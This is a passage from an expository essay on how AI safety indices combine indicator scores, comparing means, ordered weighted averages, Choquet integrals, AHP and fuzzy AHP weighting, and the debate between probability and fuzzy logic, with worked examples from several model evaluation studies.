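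When the threshold falls inside the range, the critics are right that the evidence does not decide the matter. Walley accepts that several choices may then be reasonable. A regulator still has to approve the product or not, and entering 0.5 for the unmeasured indicator would produce a decision based on an assumed value. It is better to publish the range with a separate rule for acting on it. A rule that uses the low end makes missing information count against the developer, which can often supply it, whereas using the high end leaves the risk with the public, which has no way to supply the information.

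## Weights, and how far a strength may offset a weakness

Even if the developer disclosed everything, its overall score would depend on how far the formula lets a strength offset a weakness. If it scored 92 for refusals and 60 for testing, common formulas would give an overall result from 60 to 76. Most of these formulas can be applied to ratings, membership degrees or probabilities, so choosing between fuzzy logic and probability does not determine how strict the score is.

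### Five rules for the same two ratings

The arithmetic mean, 76, allows full compensation, since a point gained on refusals makes up for a point lost on testing. The geometric mean multiplies the two ratings and takes the square root:

√(92 × 60) = 74.3

It penalises uneven ratings, and a zero on either indicator makes the whole score zero. The minimum allows no compensation, so the developer scores 60 however good its refusals are.

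An ordered weighted average, which the computer scientist Ronald Yager proposed in 1988, sorts the ratings and gives each position a weight. If the worse rating gets 0.7 and the better one 0.3, the score is:

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 92 = 69.6

A developer with 60 for refusals and 92 for testing would also get 69.6. The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, can tell these two developers apart. The designer first decides what share of the full score each set of indicators deserves on its own, known as its capacity. Suppose perfect refusals with no testing deserve 0.2, and perfect testing with no refusals deserves 0.5. Both together always deserve 1. The invented developer has 60 on both indicators and another 32 on refusals alone, so it gets:

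60 × 1 + 32 × 0.2 = 66.4

If the ratings were swapped, the score would be 60 + 32 × 0.5 = 76. The drawback is the number of capacities to choose, which is 62 for six domains and would be about 137 billion for 37 separate indicators.

| Rule | Score | Testing rating that gives the same score if refusals rise to 100 | Score if testing were 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 76 | 52 | 51 |
| Geometric mean | 74.3 | 55.2 | 30.3 |
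| Ordered weighted average | 69.6 | 56.6 | 34.6 |
| Choquet integral | 66.4 | 58 | 26.4 |
| Minimum | 60 | 60 | 10 |

If the developer perfected its refusals, its testing rating could fall by 8 points under the arithmetic mean without lowering the combined score, but by only 2 points under the Choquet integral. When testing is rated 60, the geometric mean allows almost as much offsetting as the arithmetic mean, but when testing is rated 10, it allows less than the ordered weighted average.

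The geometric mean also needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which a refusal rate has but a reviewer's rating of testing may not. On a scale of 0 to 100, a developer with 75 on both indicators scores 75 and ranks above the invented developer, who scores 74.3. If the same ratings ran from 100 to 200, the order would reverse, because the first developer would score 175 and the invented one 175.3.

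The choice of rule should depend mainly on how the safeguards work together. If a harmful request must get past two independent filters that stop 92 and 60 percent of such requests, together they stop 1 − 0.08 × 0.40, or 96.8 percent, so the strong filter makes up for the weak one. But an attacker who can either trick the model or steal its weights will choose the easier route, so the lower of the two scores better reflects the overall protection. Testing fits neither case, because it blocks nothing itself and mostly shows whether the other safeguards work. This is a reason to assign a low capacity to refusals without testing.

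### The rule is separate from the kind of number

The fuzzy score of 42 and the probability of 0.372 are both low because each demands good results on both indicators, not because of the kind of number involved. Other rules can use the same inputs:

| Input | Refusals | Testing | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, divided by 100 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.552 |
| Membership in "strong" | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.168 |
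| Probability of meeting the requirement | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.665 | 0.40 | 0.372 |

The mean of the two probabilities, 0.665, is the expected share of requirements that the developer meets. It is a valid probabilistic score, and it allows full compensation.

Terminology adds to the confusion. Mathematicians also call a capacity a "fuzzy measure", and textbooks often group ordered weighted averages with fuzzy methods, although neither capacities nor ordered weighted averages need vague categories.

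The designer has less freedom with probability once the question is fixed, because the Fréchet bounds keep the probability of meeting both requirements between 0.33 and 0.40. In fuzzy logic, the designer has to justify the choice between minimum and product on other grounds.

### Where weights come from

In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights determines how much a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on the other. If testing has a weight of 0.75 and refusals 0.25, a one-point gain in testing offsets a three-point loss in refusals, and the developer scores 68.

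Equal weights are easy to explain, but they don't give indicators equal influence. If all developers score between 88 and 96 on refusals and between 30 and 80 on testing, refusals can move an equal-weight average of the two by at most 4 points, while testing can move it by up to 25, so testing would largely decide the ranking. The AI Safety Index leaves the weights within each domain to its reviewers. This lets experts respond to the evidence, but readers can't see how much a strength on one indicator offsets a weakness on another.

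Statistical weights come from the correlations between indicators. The standard estimate of the hidden factor weights each indicator by λ / (1 − λ²), where λ is the indicator's loading. The loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 from the earlier factor analysis example give shares of 57, 27 and 16 percent. The first indicator counts more than three times as much as the third because it is a less noisy sign of what the indicators have in common. An important indicator that varies independently of the others, as the security of model weights might, would get almost no weight.

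The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, asks experts to compare two indicators at a time. They say how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) through 3 (moderately more), 5 (strongly more) and 7 (very strongly more) to 9 (extremely more). Suppose an expert rates testing 3 against refusals, weight security 2 against testing, and weight security 4 against refusals:

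| | Refusals | Testing | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Testing | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Weight security | 4 | 2 | 1 |

If A is this matrix, the weights w are the solution of:

A × w = λ_max × w

Here λ_max is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and the weights are 0.12, 0.32 and 0.56. The expert's answers don't quite fit together, since 3 × 2 is 6 rather than 4. The consistency ratio measures such mismatches:

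CR = (λ_max − n) / ((n − 1) × RI)

For n indicators, RI is the average of (λ_max − n) / (n − 1) over thousands of randomly filled matrices. It is 0.52 when n is 3. The ratio here is 0.02, well under Saaty's limit of 0.10. If the expert had called refusals twice as important as weight security, contradicting the other two answers, the ratio would be 0.70.

These weights make the undisclosed indicator the most important, so the developer's score could be anywhere from 30 to 86, compared with 51 to 84 under equal weights.

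A low consistency ratio doesn't guarantee that the weights preserve the order of the expert's answers. Suppose an expert rates indicator A 5 against B and 4 against C, and B 2 against C. The ratio is 0.09, which passes. But the weight of A is 3.7 times that of B and 5.4 times that of C, although the expert put A further ahead of B than of C. In a critique of what AHP weights mean, Bana e Costa and Vansnick call this a failure of order preservation. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP*, reply to critics more generally that the method deliberately permits a small amount of inconsistency.

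### Fuzzy AHP and its critics

Fuzzy AHP replaces each answer with a triangular fuzzy number, made up of the lowest, most plausible and highest values. An expert who thinks an indicator is about 8 times as important as another, but possibly only 6 or as much as 9, would enter (6, 8, 9). In one common version, the analyst takes the geometric mean of the lowest values in row i of the matrix, and does the same for the middle and highest values. If these means are l_i, m_i and u_i, the fuzzy weight is:

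w_i = (l_i / Σu, m_i / Σm, u_i / Σl)

Suppose an expert thinks testing is 2 to 4 times as important as refusals, with 3 the most plausible value. The fuzzy weight of testing is then (0.52, 0.75, 1.04). Averaging the three numbers for each indicator and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives 0.742 for testing and 0.258 for refusals. With these weights, the developer's score is 68.2, compared with 68 from ordinary AHP.

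The 1.04 is impossible, because a share can't exceed 1. The formula produces it by dividing the highest value for testing by a total that includes the lowest. If testing is 2 to 4 times as important, its weight must be between 0.67 and 0.80, and the score between 66.4 and 70.7. Readers can see from that range, but not from a single score of 68.2, how much the expert's doubt matters.

Saaty and Tran (2007), in *On the Invalidity of Fuzzifying Numerical Judgments in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argue that fuzzy numbers add nothing to AHP. They say that expert judgments are already fuzzy, because the scale allows intermediate values, and that no theorem shows that making them fuzzier brings the weights closer to the truth. They add that small changes to good judgments leave the weights roughly where they were, and that making bad judgments fuzzy does not correct them.

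They tested this on questions with known answers. In one test, an audience of about 30 people compared how much of seven drinks Americans consume. The others concerned the protein in seven foods and the areas of five shapes. Adding up the absolute errors in the published weights gives:

| Test | Error with AHP | Error with fuzzy AHP |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 0.042 | 0.104 |
| Protein | 0.103 | 0.167 |
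| Areas | 0.172 | 0.183 and 0.244 (two runs) |

In every test the fuzzy version made the comparisons more consistent and the weights less accurate. But three examples can't establish a general rule, especially when the inventor of the rival method picked them. The fuzzy version Saaty and Tran tested also differs from the formula above, since it searches within the triangles for a suitable set of ordinary numbers. And weights for drinks can be checked against actual consumption, but there is no known true value for how important testing is to safety.

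Broader comparisons mostly reach similar conclusions. Chan, Sun and Chung (2019) compared fuzzy and ordinary AHP on large numbers of matrices with two to nine indicators in *When should Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process be used*. The weights differed noticeably only when the triangles extended at least 0.5 to each side of the expert's answer. With four or more indicators, much of the difference came from the formula for calculating weights and would have appeared without any fuzziness. They did not try to show which weights were better. Ahmed and Kılıç (2024) addressed that question in *Does fuzzification of pairwise comparisons in analytic hierarchy process add any value?* and found that ordinary AHP generally gave significantly better results, although they thought some possible benefits of the fuzzy version deserved further study.

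Zhü (2014), in *Fuzzy analytic hierarchy process*, objects more fundamentally that the popular methods contradict both fuzzy set theory and the principles of AHP. Zhü adds that they lack a generally accepted way to rank fuzzy numbers or check results. Fedrizzi and Krejčí, in *A note on the paper 'Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process'*, answer that Zhü's evidence and reasoning are "very poor" and far from proving a fallacy. Chan and colleagues find this rebuttal convincing.

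Fuzzy AHP seems to have little practical advantage, though it isn't necessarily incoherent. Researchers still use it widely. Zolfaghari and Fang reviewed 85 articles on it from 2019 to 2024, and *An Integrated AHP–Fuzzy AHP Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models* (Jović, Domazet and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate language models for teaching software engineering. For a safety index, ordinary AHP with a published range of weights would be simpler and would show more of the experts' uncertainty.

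### A fuzzy ranking of language models

Aksoy, Adem and Dağdeviren (2025), in *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, used hesitant fuzzy AHP, a variant that lets experts answer with a range of words. Seven experts compared five criteria in pairs: fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. The scale had seven terms, from "no importance" (0) to "absolute importance" (6). A hesitant expert could answer "at least very high importance", which becomes the interval from 5 to 6.

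The researchers averaged the low and high ends of the intervals separately, which gave 2.86 and 5.00 for fairness compared with robustness. They then combined the intervals for each criterion, took the midpoint of each result and rescaled the midpoints into weights. Fairness got the largest weight and explainability the smallest. Taking the midpoint discards the hesitation the method was meant to capture, because an interval from 2 to 6 produces the same weight as a firm answer of 4.

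Only the weights used fuzzy mathematics. The same experts rated seven language models on each criterion with ordinary numbers from 1 to 10, and the final score was a weighted average of these ratings. GPT-4o came first with 6.77, followed by GPT-3.5 with 5.82. Mistral Large 2 came last with 4.94, just behind DeepSeek V3 with 4.99. Newer models have replaced all seven, so the ranking is now mainly useful as an example of the method.

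Aksoy and colleagues also tried 11 other sets of weights. Five gave one criterion 99 percent of the weight, five gave one criterion 90 percent, and one weighted all criteria equally. GPT-4o came first every time. Because the score is a weighted average, GPT-4o would also win under any weights that gave each criterion at least 0.25 percent. The elaborate weighting therefore had practically no effect on which model won, though it could have affected close results such as the one between DeepSeek and Mistral.

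The choice to average the ratings had more effect. DeepSeek's safety rating was 3.00, but its other ratings raised its total to 4.99. Under the minimum rule, it could not have scored above 3.00. Aksoy and colleagues used plain averages, which count all seven experts equally, although they write that their method gives more weight to better-informed judgments.

### Worst-case scores in the Systemic Risk Index

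*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that lets users switch between average and worst-case scores. The index covers 18 models and 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks. The items fall under the four systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

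The researchers gave each model five altered versions of every item. Four changed the wording, tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. The fifth placed the request in a simulated workplace with documents and pressure to finish a task. They left the original item out of the score because models may have seen it in training. The worst-case score is the average of each item's lowest result across the five versions.

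Scores fell by 14 to 37 points under the worst-case rule. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B had almost the same average, 72.4, but worst-case scores of 35.8 and 50.3. The near-tie in the averages depended on the weights. The workplace scenario gets half the weight, and the other four versions share the rest. If each version had counted for one fifth, Gemma would have led by about 3.5 points.

Some of the drop would occur even if models had no particular weak spots. If a model has a 0.9 probability of responding safely to each version, independently of the others, its average score is 90, but it responds safely to all five versions only 59 percent of the time. With ten versions, this falls to 35 percent. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if every model faces the same number of versions. They are still informative about misuse, since an attacker can rephrase a request many times.

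The lowest result may also come from a faulty test. In a sample of 96 rewritten items, a human rater judged that 83 percent still tested the same harm as the original, but only 67 percent did for harmful manipulation. Averaging reduces the effect of a bad rewrite, while the worst-case rule can make it the only result that counts for that item.

The worst-case score prevents a safe answer to one version of a request from offsetting an unsafe answer to another version, but it still allows a good deal of compensation across requests and across risks. In the dashboard's overview, for example, Anthropic's 85.7 on weapons of mass destruction offsets its 59.8 on manipulation in its total score of 73.5.

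Another setting lets capability lower the score, on the grounds that a more capable model can do more harm. It combines the safety score s with a capability score c in a weighted geometric mean:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

At w = 0 the score depends only on safety, and at w = 1 only on lack of capability. With w at 0.5, a model with a safety score of 90 and a capability of 60 gets 60, while a model with a safety score of 60 and a capability of 20 gets 69. The second model ranks higher despite being less safe because it is less capable. Emmerson and colleagues let the user set w, which makes the judgement about how far low capability may offset weaker safety visible. However, the 21 people who tried the dashboard were less confident about how such settings affect the rankings than about what the scores mean.

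### Keeping safety out of the average

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, went further and left safety out of their overall score. They tested agents built on 15 models with general assistant tasks and a customer service simulation, and measured four dimensions of reliability: consistency (whether repeated runs give similar results), robustness (whether small changes to the task cause failures), predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its success) and safety. The overall score is the plain average of the first three.

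Safety has a narrow meaning here. It covers how often an agent breaks rules, for example by issuing the wrong refund, and how severe the violations are:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

Rabanser and colleagues argue that averaging safety into an overall score would hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent. If safety made up a quarter of the score, those catastrophes would lower it by only 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a tiny improvement in consistency would offset the loss. They therefore report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint, which no strength elsewhere can offset.

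But the safety score is itself an average. The severity scale runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one, so an agent with serious violations in 1 percent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with minor violations in 4 percent. Both would meet a minimum safety score of 0.98. To exclude the first agent, the constraint would have to limit serious violations directly, for example to no more than one in 10,000 tasks. Checking a limit that low takes a lot of testing, since even 10,000 tasks without a serious violation would leave a considerable chance that the true rate is above the limit.

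## Does vagueness need something other than probability?

Some statisticians think nobody should calculate a fuzzy score such as the invented developer's 42, because probability is the only sound way to put numbers on uncertainty. The British statistician Dennis Lindley, who defended this position for many years, claimed in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) that probability could do anything fuzzy logic and belief functions do, and do it better. Lindley (1990) complained that "fuzzy folk" overlooked how the rules of probability follow from simpler principles. Whether he was right about vague ratings depends largely on whether a statement such as "the testing is rigorous" ever turns out to be either true or false.

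### The argument from penalties

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti imagined a game in which a person gives each of several statements a number x from 0 to 1. The penalty is (1 − x)² for each true statement and x² for each false one. Suppose a reviewer gives 0.6 to "the developer's testing would pass under standard S" and also 0.6 to "it would fail". One statement must be true and the other false, so her total penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 either way. If she had given each statement 0.5, the total would have been only 0.50 in both cases. Numbers are called admissible if no other numbers would get a lower total penalty in every case, and in de Finetti's game only probabilities are admissible.

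In 1982, Lindley extended this result to other penalties. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991) summarise his theorem in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*. If the total penalty is the sum of the separate ones, admissible numbers must be a function of probabilities, though they need not be probabilities themselves. Suppose, for example, that three outcomes are equally likely and exactly one will occur. If the penalty for giving an outcome the number x is (1 − x)³ when it occurs and x³ when it doesn't, a person does best by giving each outcome about 0.41, so the three numbers total 1.24. The formula x² / (x² + (1 − x)²) turns each number back into the outcome's probability, one third.

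Lindley concluded that Zadeh's possibility measures and Dempster-Shafer beliefs are inadmissible. For example, with no evidence about the developer's undisclosed weight security, the Dempster-Shafer belief that it meets its standard is 0, and so is the belief that it doesn't. Under de Finetti's rule, these two numbers receive a penalty of 1 whatever the truth is, twice the penalty for assigning 0.5 to each statement. Giving both statements a possibility of 1 also results in a penalty of 1.

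Goodman and colleagues reply that Lindley ruled out too much. They prove that large classes of belief functions and fuzzy measures are admissible, and that possibility measures are limits of admissible ones. For example, the square of a probability is a belief function. For a fair coin, it gives 0.25 each to heads and tails and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. Under some penalties, no other numbers beat these. This corrects Lindley's conclusion but helps little with undisclosed indicators, because his theorem still rules out a belief of 0 in both a statement and its negation. Goodman and colleagues also show that if the total penalty is not a simple sum, some admissible numbers can't be turned into probabilities.

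Defenders of probability can block this last escape by requiring a strictly proper penalty, one that people can expect to minimise only by stating what they believe. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) explains that with any proper penalty, for every incoherent set of numbers there is a set of probabilities that is penalised less in every possible case. Pruss (2021) says in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* that this also holds for continuous penalties that are not sums, and proves it under a condition weaker than continuity.

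Critics object that these proofs depend mostly on the choice of penalty. *Scoring rules* points out that changing the exponent in the squared penalty from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 invalidates one of them. Lindley's theorem is less sensitive to this change, since with either exponent the best numbers are still a function of probabilities.

### Statements that nobody can settle

All these results assume that each statement turns out true or false. Goodman and colleagues allow a third outcome, "undefined", for statements whose condition isn't met, such as "if an audit takes place, the testing will pass" when there is no audit. The penalty is then 0 whatever number the person gave. If a statement could only be undefined, the game would not constrain its number.

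Unmeasured indicators usually don't have this problem. Whether a thief copied the developer's weights last year is a definite fact, even if nobody ever discovers it. Someone who wants accurate beliefs therefore still has a reason to avoid numbers that would be worse whether or not the theft happened, although no one can calculate the penalty. With a vague indicator, however, a reviewer who has read every test log may still find that "the testing is rigorous" is neither simply true nor simply false, and then the penalty in de Finetti's game is undefined.

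One way to repair the game is to settle a vague statement at its membership degree d, so that a reviewer who gives the number x receives a penalty of (x − d)². Suppose she thinks the testing is equally likely to be rigorous to degree 0.4 or to degree 0.8. Her expected penalty is lowest if she gives 0.6, the average of the two. But such averages obey the rules of probability only if the degrees do. If the testing is known to be rigorous to degree 0.6, the minimum rule makes it "rigorous and not rigorous" to degree 0.4, so 0.4 has the lowest penalty. Probability theory requires 0 for any contradiction. The repaired game can't show whether 0.4 or 0 is right, because the number with the lowest penalty depends on how somebody defined the degrees.

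Defenders of probability also reply, on practical grounds, that decisions commit people to odds however vague their words are. Suppose an insurer would pay $60 for a ticket that returns $100 if the developer passes its audit, and $60 for another that returns $100 if it fails. Buying both would cost the insurer $120 and return only $100. Anyone whose choices imply such prices can be made to lose money whatever happens. The argument doesn't quite show that everyone needs a single probability, because people can also avoid the loss by setting separate buying and selling prices, as in Walley's interval theory.

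This reply works well for definite events. A regulator who worries about stolen weights or a failed audit has to act on some estimate of how likely they are, and those estimates should be coherent. The reply works less well for vague words. A bet on whether testing is "adequate" needs a judge, and the odds then concern the judge's ruling. A regulator who already knows exactly how the developer tested its model has nothing to bet on, but still has to decide how much moderately rigorous testing should count. A membership degree may be a reasonable way to express that.

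### Cheeseman's defence

Peter Cheeseman, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, made a broader case for probability in his 1985 paper *In Defense of Probability*. He called the newer theories of uncertainty "at best unnecessary and at worst misleading", and thought their inventors had mistakenly assumed that a probability must be a frequency. Zadeh, for example, had argued that statistical techniques can't handle vague boundaries because these have nothing to do with random variation. Cheeseman replied that no frequency is needed if a probability is a degree of belief.

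Cheeseman also rejected the complaint that a single probability can't distinguish ignorance from knowledge. He imagined a black box that prints digits. An observer who knows nothing about the box gives a probability of 0.1 that the next digit will be 7, and gives the same answer after seeing 10,000 digits in which each digit appeared 1,000 times. According to Cheeseman, an observer who must decide immediately should make the same choice in both cases. The difference in knowledge matters only if more evidence is available. It can then be expressed as a probability distribution over the probability, with a standard deviation that is large at first and falls to about 0.003. By this reasoning, a buyer needs only one number for the developer's weight security, unless they can demand an audit before deciding. In that case, they also need to know how much the audit might change the number.

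Cheeseman proposed representing a vague category by a prototype, which describes a typical member and how much members tend to differ from it. An object's degree of membership is the probability that a member of the category would have the object's features. This helps decide which of several categories fits best, but it makes a poor rating. Suppose that rigorous testing programmes have ten typical features, each present in 90 percent of them, independently of the others. A programme with all ten would get a membership of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and adding more such features to the description would lower it further. A score of 0.35 would suggest weak testing, even though no programme could fit the description better.

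Cheeseman's most general argument comes from the physicist Richard Cox, who derived the rules of probability from a few conditions on any numerical measure of plausibility. Cheeseman infers that fuzzy set theory must violate at least one of them. It satisfies several, including the requirement that the number for "not A" fall when the number for A rises. It mainly conflicts with the condition that equivalent problems have the same plausibility. In ordinary logic, "rigorous and not rigorous" is equivalent to any other contradiction and should get 0. A fuzzy logician who gives it 0.4 denies that equivalence for vague words, so Cox's conditions will persuade only people who already apply classical logic to vague words.

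Cheeseman (1985) adds in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* that probability assumes less where the two methods give different results. This seems right for definite propositions. Without information about dependence, the probability that the developer meets both requirements could be from 0.33 to 0.40, whereas the minimum rule gives 0.40.

*Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, by Dubois and Prade, is a partial reply to Cheeseman. They argue that probability can't represent every kind of uncertain knowledge, particularly partial ignorance and vagueness, but they keep its laws where those laws apply. *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, by Clark, Baldwin and colleagues, collects comments from researchers on several sides, many of whom supported using different methods for different problems. Jim Baldwin, an engineering mathematician,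 used probability for missing data and fuzzy sets for incomplete definitions, such as that of a "safe nuclear plant". Even David Spiegelhalter, a prominent Bayesian statistician, accepted that probability doesn't suit everything people call uncertainty.

### "Very likely that Mary is young"

Zadeh's case for fuzzy logic is about what a theory can express. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, Zadeh (1985) asked how probability theory would represent the statement "it is very likely that Mary is young", where both "likely" and "young" are vague, and how anyone could work out from it the likelihood that Mary is not very young.

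A fuzzy answer uses a definition that Zadeh proposed in 1968. The probability of a vague event is its average membership, weighted by the probability of each case:

P(young) = Σ p(x) × μ(x), summed over all possible ages x

Here p(x) is the probability that Mary's age is x, and μ(x) is the degree to which a person of that age is young. Suppose for simplicity that "very likely" means exactly 0.9. A common fuzzy convention squares the membership for "very", so "very young" has membership μ² and "not very young" has membership 1 − μ². If Mary's age is known and she is young to degree 0.9, the answer to Zadeh's question is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If there is a 90 percent chance that she is a child and a 10 percent chance that she is old, the answer is 0.10. All other cases with an average membership of 0.9 fall between these two. Replacing the exact 0.9 with a membership function for "very likely" would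 blur the ends of this range.

The example supports Zadeh only in part. His average is an ordinary expected value, which a probabilist could also calculate after choosing a function that assigns each age a degree of youth. Probability theory doesn't supply that function, though, and a sharp definition such as "under 30" would lose the distinction between a woman of 31 and one of 80. The average is also 0.9 in both cases above, although the first involves only the vagueness of "young" and the second only uncertainty about Mary's age. Zadeh's definition therefore merges the two kinds of number that Bezdek's bottle example distinguishes, and a safety index that published such an average would need to show separately how much came from vagueness and how much from uncertainty.

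*The P-T Probability Framework for Semantic Communication, Falsification, Confirmation, and Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) distinguishes the truth value, which is the degree to which a word fits a particular case, from the logical probability, which is the average of that degree over cases.

Zadeh's comment in *Clark and colleagues* lists three features of uncertain information: vague words, coarse information (such as knowing only that Mary was born in March) and probabilities. He considers Bayesian methods appropriate when only probabilities are present. Dempster-Shafer theory can also handle some kinds of coarse information, while fuzzy logic is for vague words. The developer's refusal rate is a matter of probability, its testing rating involves a vague word, and a statement that "an outside firm reviewed our security last year" would be coarse information about the third indicator.

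Zadeh (2002), in *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic*, recalled that people had called fuzzy logic a disguised version of probability almost from the start. He had long answered that the two theories complement each other, but he now went further and argued that probability theory should be based on fuzzy logic.

The statisticians Michael Laviolette, John Seaman and colleagues disagreed. Their paper *A Probabilistic and Statistical View of Fuzzy Methods*, published with replies in the journal *Technometrics* in 1995, offered simpler statistical alternatives to fuzzy methods, mainly for industrial control and quality control. Their approach would suit the grades of good, fair or poor that ten reviewers gave the invented developer's testing. The grades average 60 points, with a standard error of about 8, so a second panel drawn from the same pool could easily average 50 or 70. A table of membership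 degrees wouldn't show this uncertainty.

Zadeh replied in the same issue that the two theories are complementary, and Abraham Kandel and colleagues defended a "very real distinction" between fuzzy and statistical methods. A year earlier, Dubois and Prade had answered a similar paper by Laviolette and Seaman, calling fuzzy sets a "convenient fiction". The statistical method is better for estimating how much reviewers disagree, but it needs the same points for each grade as the fuzzy method, so someone still has to judge what "fair" testing is worth.

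### Computing "and" from degrees alone

One can also accept that vague statements have degrees of truth but object to how fuzzy logic combines them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, the truth value of a compound statement depends only on the truth values of its parts. Logicians call this truth-functionality. Someone who knows the degrees of truth of A and B can therefore calculate that of "A and B" without knowing what A and B are about.

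The philosopher Kit Fine argued in 1975 that the degree of truth of a vague "and" sentence doesn't depend only on the degrees of its parts. If a patch of colour is halfway between red and orange, "it is red" and "it is not red" are both true to degree 0.5. The minimum rule then gives "it is red and it is not red" a degree of 0.5, although Fine would call this a contradiction and simply false. "It is red and it is red" only repeats itself, so it should have a degree of 0.5, while the contradiction should have 0. Both sentences combine 0.5 with 0.5, so no function of the two degrees can produce both answers.

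Fuzzy logicians can reply that people sometimes say "it is and it isn't" about borderline cases. This reply is somewhat convincing for a single word but less so for words that exclude each other. Suppose an index gives credit for model weights that are "freely available" and for weights that are "closely guarded". A developer that shares its weights with a few hundred universities might fit each description to degree 0.5. A rule that requires both would then be satisfied to degree 0.5, even though no weights could clearly be both.

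Phelps (1984), in *Fuzzy Sets, Probability & the Nature of Uncertainty*, gave an example where the minimum rule produces too low a value. A goldfish is more typical of a "pet fish" than of a "pet" or a "fish", but under this rule its membership in "pet fish" can't exceed its membership in "pet" or in "fish". Phelps thought fuzzy sets suit judgements of similarity better than probability does, for example whether a psychiatrist's couch is more like a chair or a bed. But he saw little reason to trust the fuzzy rules for combining such judgements, because the rules of probability follow from principles of rational behaviour and he knew of no such derivation for the minimum and maximum rules.

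The computer scientist Charles Elkan turned this kind of objection into a theorem. He presented it at a conference in 1993, in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, and Elkan, Berenji and colleagues (1994) published a later version with replies from other researchers. The theorem assumes the usual minimum, maximum and 1 − x rules, and that logically equivalent statements have the same degree. Elkan then takes two formulas that are equivalent in classical logic:

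not (A and not B)

B or (not A and not B)

Let A be "the model is dangerous" and B "its safeguards are adequate". Both formulas then express the requirement that a dangerous model must have adequate safeguards. If A has degree 0.3 and B has degree 0.6, the results are:

1 − min(0.3, 0.4) = 0.7

max(0.6, min(0.7, 0.4)) = 0.6

With a pass mark of 0.65, the developer would meet the requirement under one wording and fail it under the other. Elkan proves that if the two formulas must always agree, B's degree must equal either A's degree or 1 minus A's degree. If A were 0.3, every other statement would have to be 0.3 or 0.7. If even one statement were completely true, every statement would have a degree of 0 or 1, and no vagueness would be left.

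Probabilities don't have this problem. If A and B have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 and are independent, both formulas have a probability of 0.88. If they are dependent, the probability can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1, but it is still the same for both formulas. The drawback is that the probabilities of A and B alone don't determine this value.

The usual reply is that the two formulas are not equivalent in fuzzy logic. Even under the fuzzy rules, the second formula can be rewritten as "(B or not A) and (B or not B)". The first half has a degree of 0.7, the same as the other formula. In classical logic "B or not B" is always true and can be dropped, but here its degree is 0.6, which explains the whole difference between the two formulas. Someone who thinks that safeguards can be partly adequate has no reason to drop it. A published review of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001)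 calls the theorem almost obvious because it combines fuzzy rules with a classical idea of equivalence.

Elkan himself called the assumption about equivalence the most controversial one. He added that giving up the law "B or not B" is not enough, because the degrees still collapse in intuitionistic logic, which lacks that law. Keeping only the equivalences that hold for the minimum and maximum avoids the collapse, but in his view it allows only limited reasoning. The reply therefore defeats the claim that fuzzy logic contradicts itself, but an editor of a safety index who simplified a fuzzy rule by the ordinary laws of logic could still change a company's score without noticing. The published method would have to include the exact wording of each rule.

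One of Elkan's other examples is less convincing. He defines a watermelon as a melon that is red inside and green outside, and supposes that the evidence for red has strength 0.5 and the evidence for green 0.8. The minimum rule gives 0.5 for "watermelon". Elkan thinks the answer should be higher because the two signs reinforce each other. But the probability of being both red and green can't exceed the probability of being red, so probability theory also gives no more than 0.5 unless the green skin is first used to raise the probability of red. The mistake is to combine strengths before each one reflects all the evidence, and it can happen with any method.

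Elkan also searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no report of a working expert system that mainly used fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. Almost all of fuzzy logic's successes were in controllers, such as the one in a car's automatic transmission. These controllers typically had fewer than 100 rules, never used one rule's conclusion as another's input, and had their numbers adjusted by engineers or algorithms until they performed well. Elkan attributed their success to these features rather than to the fuzzy operators. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, considers the distinction between controllers and expert systems unfounded, but agrees that supporters of fuzzy logic still have to explain why it is a good model of vagueness.

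A fuzzy safety score, like a controller, has a short list of rules, especially if each indicator feeds directly into the result. But the score can't be adjusted the way engineers adjust a controller's rules when they see a car change gear badly, because nobody can observe a company's true safety.

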